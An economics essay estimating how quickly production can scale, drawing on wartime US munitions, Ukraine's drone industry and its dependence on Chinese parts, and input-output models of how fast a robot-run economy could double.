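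*c*(*n*) = *c*(1) × *n*^(−*b*)

where *c*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*th unit and each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−*b*). Suppose each doubling cuts cost by 20%. The thousandth unit then costs about 11% as much as the first, because a thousand is almost exactly ten doublings. The next thousand units bring only one more 20% cut, and the one after that takes a further two thousand. A factory therefore makes its largest savings early, and if its output levels off, each further saving takes longer to arrive.

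Liberty ships are the standard example of learning through practice, because build times fell sharply as the yards gained experience. But that fall overstates what practice alone achieved, since the yards were also getting more equipment and sacrificing some quality. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) uses archival records to examine output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards. It finds that the gains were strongly associated with more capital per worker and with lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. The published version (Thompson 2001) shows that estimates of learning change once the new data on capital are included, and again finds that some of the gain came at the expense of quality.

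For a broader test, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, assembled an unusually large collection of data on American military products. In peacetime, falling costs attract more buyers, so it is hard to tell whether higher output lowers costs or lower costs raise output. Wartime orders depended largely on military need. Production also rose and then fell, which helps to separate the effect of cumulative output from the effect of time. Cumulative output and a general time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If half of the fall came with time regardless of orders, a government that doubles its orders can speed up only the other half.

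*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) gives the best evidence that high demand can itself raise productivity. Ilzetzki digitised wartime records of aircraft production and used changes in military strategy to identify shifts in demand. These shifts, such as a need for more bombers and fewer planes of another type, came from the course of the war and not from how well a particular plant was run. Higher demand raised productivity on the production line mainly in plants already close to capacity, where managers improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mostly used more of it.

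In an early presentation of the work, Ilzetzki (2021) put the productivity gain at 0.2% for each 1% rise in demand. If that held for a rise as large as tenfold, a production line would become about 1.6 times as productive, but the plant would still need about six times as much labour and equipment. Experience and pressure made the surge larger, but they could not have sustained it without more workers and machines.

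### Did productivity rise at all?

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 11% in total. He estimates that it fell 1.4% a year over the whole period from 1941 to 1948, after growing about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941.

He blames the sudden change in what factories made. Rockoff recalls Field's example of Ford in 1927, when switching from the Model T to the Model A cut yearly output from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 while the company retooled. Much of American industry went through a similar changeover in 1942, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages. Kuznets's wartime estimates fit this account. He judged that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime industries in 1939.

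Falling costs for individual weapons don't refute Field. Suppose a factory makes B-24 bombers more cheaply every month, then stops to retool for the larger B-29, which starts out expensive and also becomes cheaper. Productivity rises while the factory makes each model, yet it may be no higher at the end than at the start. To compare the two, an economist has to decide how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much, flew farther and carried more, but the government was the only buyer, so there was no market price to show their relative value.

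Field considers his comparison of 1941 with 1948 the most reliable because both were largely peacetime years. But the size of the decline depends on how he counts the war plants. His 2018 paper left out government-owned capital and found a fall of 0.55% a year. The later estimate of 1.4% is larger entirely because it includes that capital. If some of the plants were of little use after the war, the larger estimate partly reflects idle buildings rather than less productive factories. Output per hour worked, which doesn't depend on how capital is counted, barely grew over the same period.

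Robert Gordon, the best-known defender of the opposite view, calls the war an economic miracle. He argues that firms applied wartime lessons in peacetime and that people don't forget how to produce efficiently. Rockoff largely accepts Field's view that few of these lessons were useful after the war, but suggests that wartime success may have made engineers and managers more confident and more willing to invest. He admits that he has little direct evidence for this.

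Ilzetzki's results are easier to reconcile with Field's than Gordon's are, because a plant can learn to make more of one aircraft while manufacturing as a whole loses output to retooling and shortages. Even if Gordon is right, higher productivity could explain only a small part of a 28-fold rise in munitions production.

### When the orders fell

Part of the levelling off came from falling demand rather than limits on production. By late 1943 the armed forces could see that they would soon have enough of many weapons, and they began to cut orders. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the later declines to falling orders, because the mills could have produced more. In their statistical tests, growth in total munitions output speeds up in January 1942 and slows around the end of 1943.

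Production of different weapons peaked at different times as military needs changed. Aircraft output stayed high until March 1944 because bombers were still suffering heavy losses and new models were replacing old ones. Ammunition output peaked only in January 1945, after planners had underestimated how long Germany and Japan would keep fighting.

The cuts left spare capacity, which led to a political fight over how to use it. Nelson wanted to let some factories return to civilian goods. The army feared that this would weaken the war effort and would have preferred that idle workers wait for war jobs, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. The army forced Nelson out in the summer of 1944. Output that year therefore wasn't the most American industry could have made.

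But growth had slowed before the largest cuts. By Kuznets's preferred estimate, war output rose only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943, and labour was scarce. It is unclear how much of that slowdown came from a lack of workers and how much from orders that were already levelling off. Either way, there was little room for another surge. Arms already made up about 40% of national output, so doubling them again would have required 80%, unless the economy itself doubled, which would have taken six and a half years at its wartime pace.

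## How fast did Ukraine expand drone production, and what did it depend on?

Ukraine's drone output grew about 2,000-fold in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. That was much faster than any American war industry grew in the 1940s, and Ukraine did it mostly without large factories. The best yearly series comes from *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026), a survey for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group. The table adds two figures for 2026, as well as the multiples and doubling times.

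| Year | Drones produced | Growth multiple | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2,000 | | |
| 2023 | 600,000 | 300x | 6 weeks |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 3.7x | 6 months |
| 2025 | 4 million | 1.8x | 14 months |
| 2026, target set by January | 7 million | 1.75x | 15 months |
| 2026, president's figure | 10 million | 2.5x | 9 months |

Ukraine's drone output doubled eleven times between 2022 and 2025, but eight of those doublings came in 2023, when the industry was still less than a sixth of its 2025 size. The 2022 figure is the least certain. The research group StateWatch counted 1,200 drones that year, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2025), while the British defence institute RUSI gives 3,000 to 5,000. Output could therefore have grown anywhere from 120-fold to 500-fold in 2023.

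The later years are more useful. Output grew 3.7x and then 1.8x, similar to American airframe production, which grew 3.5x in 1942 and 2.4x in 1943. By 2025 Ukraine's drone output was growing a little more slowly than the yearly doubling that forecasters project for AI-run industry. If the president's figure for 2026 is right, growth has since sped up again.

Counting drones also exaggerates the growth, because most of the new ones were small and cheap. *Game of drones* (2025), a study from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, puts the industry's sales at 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022, 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion in 2024. Sales therefore doubled about every 15 months, before adjusting for inflation. These figures probably miss a good part of the industry, since the Defence Ministry ordered 114 billion hryvnias' worth of drones in 2024 alone. Even so, sales clearly grew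 far more slowly than the number of drones.

### Output, orders, deliveries and capacity

Ukrainian officials publish several kinds of drone figures, and news reports often mix them up. In October 2024 the ministry announced that it had ordered 1.6 million drones and received 1.28 million, according to Aviacionline's *Ukraine's Defense Forces receive 200,000 unmanned systems per month in 2025* (2025). The ministry expected another 367,000 by the end of the year, for a total of about 1.65 million. This is close to StateWatch's count of 1.7 million drones made in 2024, excluding those ordered by charities, military units and city councils. These orders probably explain most of the gap between these figures and the 2.2 million in the table.

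Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal said Ukraine's armed forces received 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). The ministry's purchasing agency supplied 2.4 million of them. An FPV drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Most carry explosives and crash into their target.

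The 2026 figures are harder to reconcile. In January, the target was 7 million drones (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*). In June, President Volodymyr Zelensky expected Ukraine to make about 10 million that year and said it could make twice as many (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later, he said Ukraine was already making 10 million a year and planned to make 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

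In October the ministry issued new figures on drone orders and deliveries. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, is misleading because the figures did not cover production and a 3.7-fold increase is a rise of 270%. Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026) gives the ministry's statement more fully. In recent months the agency had ordered about 5.5 times as many drones as in the same months of 2025. Its FPV orders for 2026 already exceeded those for all of 2025 by 54%, and FPV deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold.

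These figures allow a rough check on Zelensky's 10 million. If the agency ordered about as many FPV drones in 2025 as it received, it had ordered about 3.7 million by October 2026. The FPV drones it received in 2025 equalled about 60% of Ukraine's total drone output. At the same ratio, 3.7 million would imply total output of about 6 million, and the agency is likely to order more before the end of the year. The rise in deliveries suggests a higher total, but deliveries cannot exceed orders for long. Output of 7 or 8 million therefore seems better supported than 10 million.

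### Why world production grew so much more slowly

Denain and Rivière estimate that the war raised growth in world FPV production only from 1.11x to 1.32x a year. The main reason for the contrast with Ukraine is that the world already made drones in large numbers. They put total drone production at 16 million in 2025, doubling every 33 months, which implies about 12.4 million in 2024. Ukraine's extra 1.8 million drones in 2025 would have increased that total by only 15%, even though they nearly doubled Ukraine's own output. (A 33-month doubling time is 1.29x a year, so the "FPV" estimate may really describe small drones in general.)

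Many of the new Ukrainian drones also replaced imports. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* estimates that Ukraine imported 530,000 drones in 2022, about a hundred times as many as it made. In 2024 Ukraine made 2.2 million and, by OSW's count, imported nearly 600,000 light ones from China. Its total supply rose about fivefold in two years, or 2.3x a year, while domestic output rose more than a thousandfold. The 2022 import figure is shaky, because Ukrainian customs had no separate category for drones until 2023. But a doubling time of about ten months describes the growth in Ukraine's supply better than the six weeks in the table.

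When a workshop in Kyiv bolts Chinese motors and a Chinese camera to a frame, the drone counts as Ukrainian output, although Chinese factories did much of the work. Those factories already made such parts for the world's hobby and camera drones, so their output had to grow by a far smaller percentage than Ukraine's drone count did.

### Workshops and direct orders

A basic FPV drone consists of a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio link and a few circuit boards. At first nearly all the parts came from the hobby market. Savchii and Schönborn put the average price at $500, or $1,000 with a thermal camera for flying at night. A heavy bomber drone costs $15,000 to $25,000.

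Early in the war the army had little money for drones, so volunteers raised funds and assembled many themselves, often at home. The Snake Island Institute counts 7 manufacturers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. By these counts, average output per manufacturer fell from about 6,900 drones in 2023 to 4,400 or less in 2024, so total output grew that year only because there were more manufacturers. In 2025 the growth seems to have come from higher output per manufacturer instead. Savchii and Schönborn still count about 500 makers of aerial systems, which works out at 8,000 drones each.

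Small workshops are harder for Russia to find and bomb than a large plant, but they also left Ukraine's drone forces with more than 250 models of uneven quality. German aircraft production in the Second World War suffered from having many different models, though fewer than Ukraine has. Ukraine could probably tolerate the variety because so many of its models use similar motors, batteries and circuit boards, which Chinese factories mass-produce.

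Company accounts also suggest that the assemblers buy in much of what goes into their drones. According to Savchii and Schönborn, TAF Industries, a large FPV maker, had revenue of $130 million in 2024 with 71 employees. Ukrspecsystems, which makes fixed-wing reconnaissance drones, had slightly less revenue with 1,075 employees. TAF could hardly have brought in that much with so few people unless other firms did most of the manufacturing.

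Changes in taxes and purchasing helped the workshops grow. In 2023 parliament waived value added tax and customs duties on imported drones and parts. Cities could also give 10% to 100% of local income tax to the military units registered there, and brigades used the money to buy drones directly from manufacturers. The government ended this arrangement around the start of 2024 and moved the revenue to the central budget.

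Later reforms had mixed results. Certification rules introduced in December 2024 were meant to deal with the variety of models, but OSW found that they slowed purchasing and created openings for corruption. In mid-2025 the ministry launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where brigades choose drones and the purchasing agency signs the contracts, pays and arranges delivery. By mid-2026 goods in stock arrived in nine days on average, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026). The marketplace handled only about 200,000 FPV drones in 2025, so it can't explain much of the growth through that year.

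Direct contact with soldiers also sped up design. ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, an interview with an analyst from the Snake Island Institute, credits modular designs, reassembly at the front and quick feedback from units. Manufacturers that make their own flight controllers, the boards that keep a drone stable, can test a change in combat within days, while getting a modified product from China takes weeks or months.

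Ukraine expanded drone production quickly but did not always choose the right designs. Its forces had drones guided by optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, as early as 2023, but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Russia then used fibre-guided drones in large numbers from early 2025. Ukraine tested new ones that March and delivered the first to its troops in April.

The average drone became cheaper, mainly because FPVs made up a larger share of output. Dividing OSW's revenue figures by output gives about 73,000 hryvnias per drone in 2023 and 45,000 in 2024, a fall of nearly 40%. There is weaker evidence that any given type became cheaper. Assembling battery packs in Ukraine lowered their cost, and Ukrainian thermal cameras now sell for about as much as comparable Chinese ones. But Chinese export limits pushed up the prices of other parts.

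### Chinese parts

Ukraine quickly took over final assembly of its drones. Domestic production made up about 1% of its drone supply in 2022 and overtook imports in 2023. In 2024, 96.2% of the drones supplied to its forces were Ukrainian, according to the defence minister in UNN's *Ukraine produces more than 96 percent of drones for the army* (2024).

Ukraine has been slower to produce its own parts. Savchii and Schönborn give these shares for Ukrainian-made parts in the country's unmanned systems, and the share domestic producers could reach within a year.

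| Part | Made in Ukraine | Possible within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frames | 85% | 100% |
| Radio control links | 70% | 100% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% |
| Electric motors | 12% | 50% |

Ukraine had no producer of drone motors in 2023, so even 12% is an achievement. The Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'* reports that Motor-G, the country's largest producer, took seven months to build a prototype and a year and a half to reach mass production. By August 2025 it was making almost 100,000 motors a month, enough for about 25,000 four-motor drones, or a tenth of the FPV drones Ukraine was receiving each month. Motor-G still imports its magnets, and no Ukrainian company is likely to make them soon.

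The other parts in the table also depend on imports. Ukrainian companies assemble flight controllers, but the usual chip for displaying speed and altitude on the pilot's screen comes only from China. Their thermal cameras contain foreign lenses and sensors. Battery makers have more choice because they can buy cells from South Korea and Taiwan. Ukraine makes very few daytime cameras, according to Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site.

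According to customs data, China's share of Ukraine's imported drone parts, by value, fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025, and most of the rest came from the European Union. But 29 of the 30 manufacturers in the Snake Island Institute's survey still imported from China, and only 5% of the members of Ukraine's defence industry association reported using no Chinese parts. Some of the "European" parts may also be Chinese ones that traders resold, since OSW finds that most Chinese drone goods reach Ukraine through other countries.

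The Chinese drone maker DJI stopped direct sales to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, and the price of its popular Mavic 3 in Ukraine rose from about $2,600 to $2,900. China has also tightened its export rules several times. In September 2023 it began to require licences for some engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment, and a year later it restricted a wider range of parts, including motors and flight controllers. Some parts tripled in price, and 12 of the 30 surveyed manufacturers reported delays.

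Ukraine's output still grew 3.7x in 2024 and 1.8x in 2025. Manufacturers bought through intermediaries in countries such as Poland and Vietnam. One company head said this added only 1% or 2% to prices, though the delays were a bigger problem. Orders and deliveries were still rising a year after China announced new limits on rare earths in October 2025, which FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025) had warned might halt the industry.

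This doesn't show that Ukraine could manage without China, because parts still got past the limits and Chinese companies had good reason to keep selling. A complete embargo would do much more damage, although OSW thinks one is unlikely. Competition for parts can also hurt production. TAF's founder was negotiating to buy a Chinese factory's whole output, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers acquired the factory.

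Like Ukraine, a side in a production race can make millions of weapons with little industry of its own, as long as a larger industrial power sells it parts. This could help a human government or an AI that controlled only a few workshops, but the supplier could slow or stop either one's production.

### Unused capacity

By 2025 the industry could reportedly make up to 10 million drones a year, so its output of 4 million used about 40% of its capacity. Zelensky similarly claims that it could make 20 million in 2026, and Novinky's *Vyrobíme 20 milionů dronů ročně, když spojenci pomohou, slibují Ukrajinci* (2026) reports that reaching this number depends on money from allies.

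Ten or twenty million drones would be a large expense for Ukraine, whose 2026 budget sets aside $16.5 billion for developing and buying all weapons and equipment. Ten million extra FPV drones at $500 each would cost $5 billion. Twenty million drones at the average price of the ministry's 2024 orders, about $1,700, would cost $34 billion, about twice the weapons budget.

Ukraine has also been slow to spend some of the money on offer. According to Powers, 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available for 2026 was still unused in October of that year. Even so, the ministry ordered drones worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier.

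American war production slowed partly because workers and materials ran short, whereas Ukraine's drone makers seem to have run short of orders first. But their spare capacity is mostly for assembly. Building 20 million four-motor drones a year would take 80 million motors, and Motor-G makes about 1.2 million a year. Nearly all the rest would have to come from China, so the estimate of 20 million drones assumes that Chinese suppliers could and would sell that many motors.

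### Shells, missiles and heavier robots

Artillery shell makers have no hobby market to draw on. They need forges, machine shops and chemical plants for the explosives, which volunteers cannot set up at home. The Kyiv Post reported in February 2025 that Ukraine had hoped to receive about three million shells in a year, but the promised European deliveries fell through because of production delays and arguments over which countries' factories would get the orders. Home-made FPV drones helped to fill the gap. Shell production in the United States and Europe started from existing factories and has grown about 1.7x a year during the war.

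Missiles also need specialised plants, and large plants in Ukraine are targets for Russian air attacks, which have kept much of the country's arms production in small workshops. Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones and cruise missiles, has been building its solid rocket fuel plant in Denmark since December 2025.

Ground robots are closer than FPV drones to the machines an AI-run industry would need. Ukraine's forces received nearly 15,000 in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Each costs $20,000 to $30,000, so their total value was about a quarter that of the 3 million FPV drones. Tripling in a year is fast for a heavier product, but 90% of these robots carried supplies or evacuated the wounded, and they are much simpler than a robot that could replace a factory worker.

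Denain and Rivière expect drone production to respond much faster than humanoid robot production to a jump in demand, because a humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 precision gears and a proper production line. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, at least ten times their estimate for humanoids. The humanoid estimate matters more for compounding growth, because humanoids, unlike FPV drones, could help build the next factory.

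## How fast could a fully automated economy double with today's production methods?

Once robots do all the work, an economy can grow as fast as its factories and machines can produce copies of themselves. That speed depends on facts such as how much equipment it takes to make a ton of steel, and governments already collect most of this data. Estimates of the doubling time based on these data mostly fall between nine months and two years.

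### The value a factory adds in a year

The simplest estimate compares the value a factory adds in a year with what the factory is worth. Davidson and Hadshar use this method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year after paying for materials and parts, it could in effect pay for a second factory in one year. If it adds only $500 million a year, paying for a second one would take two years.

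American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints both figures as billions, which must be a slip, and prints its formula upside down.) Dividing the value of the capital by the value added each year gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. This assumes that the new factories produce nothing until the stock has doubled. If every new machine went to work as soon as it was finished, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and would double in about 17 months, or longer once wear is counted.

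Davidson and Hadshar start from a doubling time of two years and make three adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they consider this a small problem because determined builders have done it faster. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would cost money too, but they think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for this. The third adjustment accounts for most of the change and has the least evidence behind it. They guess that very capable AI managers and robot operators could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings it to roughly a year or less.

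Manufacturing also can't reproduce itself alone. It needs mines, power stations and roads, and much of its output is food and other consumer goods, which are no use for building factories.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

Davidson and Hadshar also imagine a humanoid robot that can do any manual job, and calculate how soon it would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with expert AI direction, get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

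Davidson and Hadshar don't think robots could double that fast. The $100,000 price includes only a small part of the cost of the robot factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the maker would have to recover the cost in one year, and this part of the price would rise tenfold. Factories also take one or two years to build, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. These two problems raise the estimate to one or two years. They then halve it, assuming AI would replace engineers and managers whose pay might account for half the cost of a robot, which again gives about a year or less.

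This method rightly gets less weight. A robot's work is worth $240,000 only while workers are scarce and there are machines for it to operate. A million extra robots would each be worth far less without new factories to work in. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, and calculates that it would pay for itself in only six weeks. Yet he estimates the whole economy would take about a year to double, because robots are a small part of what has to be built.

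The note mostly puts the first doubling times at about a year, but its last line on the subject gives "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while products in high demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years.

### A two-good economy

A more thorough method is to count every industry that would have to grow, using an input-output table. This is a grid with a row for each product and a column for each industry. The steel row in the car makers' column, for example, shows how many dollars of steel they use per dollar of cars they make. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

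The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and by Binder's account he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. An imaginary economy with two goods, machines and steel, shows how this works. In a year, a machine can make either 1.5 new machines or 3 tonnes of steel. Each new machine contains one tonne of steel, and a tenth of the existing machines wear out every year. The economy starts with 100 machines.

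- If 50 machines build machines and 50 make steel, they can produce 75 new machines and 150 tonnes of steel. Half the steel goes to waste, and the stock grows to 165 after wear.
- If 90 build machines and 10 make steel, there are only 30 tonnes of steel, enough for 30 new machines. The stock grows to 120.

The best split uses all the steel and keeps every machine running. If *x* is the share of machines that build machines, this happens when 1.5*x* = 3(1 − *x*), so *x* is two thirds. The 100 machines then produce 100 tonnes of steel and 100 new machines. Ten old machines wear out, so the stock grows to 190. The growth multiple is 1.9x and the doubling time is 13 months.

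This calculation assumes that new machines start work only at the end of the year. If they started at once, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of 0.9 a year. It would multiply by e^0.9, or about 2.5, each year and double every ln 2 / 0.9 years, or about nine months. Binder's growth rates are also continuous.

With hundreds of goods, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *x* lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials and parts an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *K* the buildings and equipment it needs. The equation means that output must cover current materials, replacements and expansion at rate *g*. Only one mix of industries allows all of them to grow together at the highest possible rate, and a computer can find it.

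### The result for the United States

Binder applied this method to 2017 American data in the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, revised in May 2026. The tables cover 402 industries, and he uses the 398 that have a matching product. He adds two industries, robots and computing, to replace the workers. One $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees. An eight-chip AI server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, does the thinking for about 130 employees.

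The table shows how the rate changes as Binder adds one cost after another. "Emergency use" means factories run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stop for maintenance. The last column assumes they never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between those two cases.

| Costs included | Current use of equipment | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
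| No labour costs at all | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Also dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Also construction delays | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Also consumption | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

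The familiar doubling time of "about a year" is therefore a fair summary of the fourth row, provided the economy uses its equipment intensively and consumes none of its output.

The results are similar for other rich countries. Binder used coarser tables with 45 industries for 18 of them and left out labour costs. The average doubling time was 1.3 years, the same as for the United States in those tables, and Germany's was 1.8. He excluded Ireland and Britain from the average because their figures looked unreliable. The comparison doesn't include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

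The American estimate is also less detailed than its 398 industries suggest. The data on buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broad groups, so Binder has to assume that every industry within a group needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output. If the makers of some essential machine need far more capital than the rest of their group, the calculation misses the difference. This could matter for semiconductors, for example.

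Davidson and Hadshar's similar answer is not independent confirmation, because they credit Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the value-added method. Binder built on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates also use capital data from the same government agency.

### If robots or computing cost more

In a table in Binder's August 2026 article, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18. At current use, the doubling time rises from 15 months to 25. These effects are larger than Binder's text implies, since he writes that even a tenfold rise would not slow growth significantly.

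Binder takes his computing requirement from an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, but the plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold change isn't extreme either. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find a similar sensitivity with a much simpler model. At 10^15 operations a second and 2023 prices, they estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, cheap enough for the economy to grow 30% a year if it saved a fifth of its output. At 10^16 operations a second, it would have to save all its output to grow that fast. Chip prices are falling, so this becomes less of a problem the later full automation arrives.

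### Ore and fuel

Fast growth would use up the best mineral deposits. To allow for this, Binder raises the amount of equipment that mines and wells need for a given output. He expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases for metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

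Copper is the metal most likely to limit growth. Average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. In an economy ten times today's size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock and could take hundreds of times as much energy to extract. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the wiring would be somewhat bulkier.

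Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large (two doublings) would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that, at the costs he expects in 2030, an economy running entirely on nuclear power would grow at 0.50 a year and one running on solar panels with batteries at 0.45. Those rates give doubling times of 17 and 18 months before counting construction delays, so the table's allowance for more expensive fuel looks too small for an economy without fossil fuels. The solar figure is probably optimistic, because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which would not last through the night.

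### Construction delays

Delays slow growth more in a fast-growing economy. Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing, and in an economy that doubles every ten months, a two-year project ties them up for more than two doublings. If each new machine in the two-good economy takes six months to enter service, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy *g* + 0.1 = e^(−0.5*g*). This gives 0.63 instead of 0.9, and the doubling time rises from nine months to 13.

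For the American economy at emergency use, an average delay of six months for buildings lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.49. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before they finish. The table's six-month delay therefore means a typical factory takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take longer. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delay and gets 0.68, compared with 0.63 in the simpler version, so the simplification doesn't change the result much.

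### Consumption and weapons

All these rates except the one in the last row assume that nobody consumes anything. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That is twice ten months, so the estimate seems to leave out construction delays and to count only output that remains after replacing worn-out equipment. With the delays and more expensive fuel in the table, halving the rate gives a doubling time of 28 months.

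In a production race, weapons count as consumption because they can't be used to build factories. Spending half of output on arms would slow an AI-run industry's growth as much as spending half on holidays and houses. If an industry that reinvested everything doubled every ten months, it would grow 64-fold in five years, but it would have no weapons if an enemy attacked in year three. An industry that spent half its output on arms would double every 20 months and grow eightfold over the same five years.

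### An economy already arranged for growth

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no economy today is close to that mix. Binder compares each industry's share of today's US output with its share in the fastest-growing mix.

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
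| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Machinery's share of output would have to rise to 16 times its present level. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Restaurants and law firms cannot switch to making machine tools, so the United States would first have to build most of this heavy industry, which Binder expects to take several years.

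So an economy that has completed this change and still uses today's methods could double in about a year at the fastest. Binder calls this speed a conservative lower bound because he expects AI to find better methods. Both descriptions are correct, since the first assumes today's methods and the second allows for better ones. But the lower bound doesn't mean that growth would start at this speed.

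### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Economic theory doesn't rule out a yearly doubling. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can replace workers. In the simplest, total output is *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are the numbers of machines that one machine and one worker can build in a year. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of what the machines make and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. In the two-good economy, this is 1.0 − 0.1, or 90% a year.

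Because factories have so far needed workers, rich countries have had to grow mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that accumulating capital explains little of modern growth by itself, compared with gains in efficiency. That seems to count against the forecast, but the need for workers helps to explain it.

Limited land and minerals would slow growth only gradually in these models. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of the economy below 5%. If the share stayed at 5%, each machine would still produce about 70% as much as at the start after the number of machines had doubled ten times. But their favoured model assumes that machines can partly substitute for scarce resources. A resource with no substitute would eventually stop growth altogether.

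Economists who forecast small effects from AI often assume it will be less capable than full automation requires. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because many of the tasks it can help with are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Binder replies that this assumes AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities. The reply is fair, since Acemoglu's estimate is no guide to growth in an economy where robots do everything.

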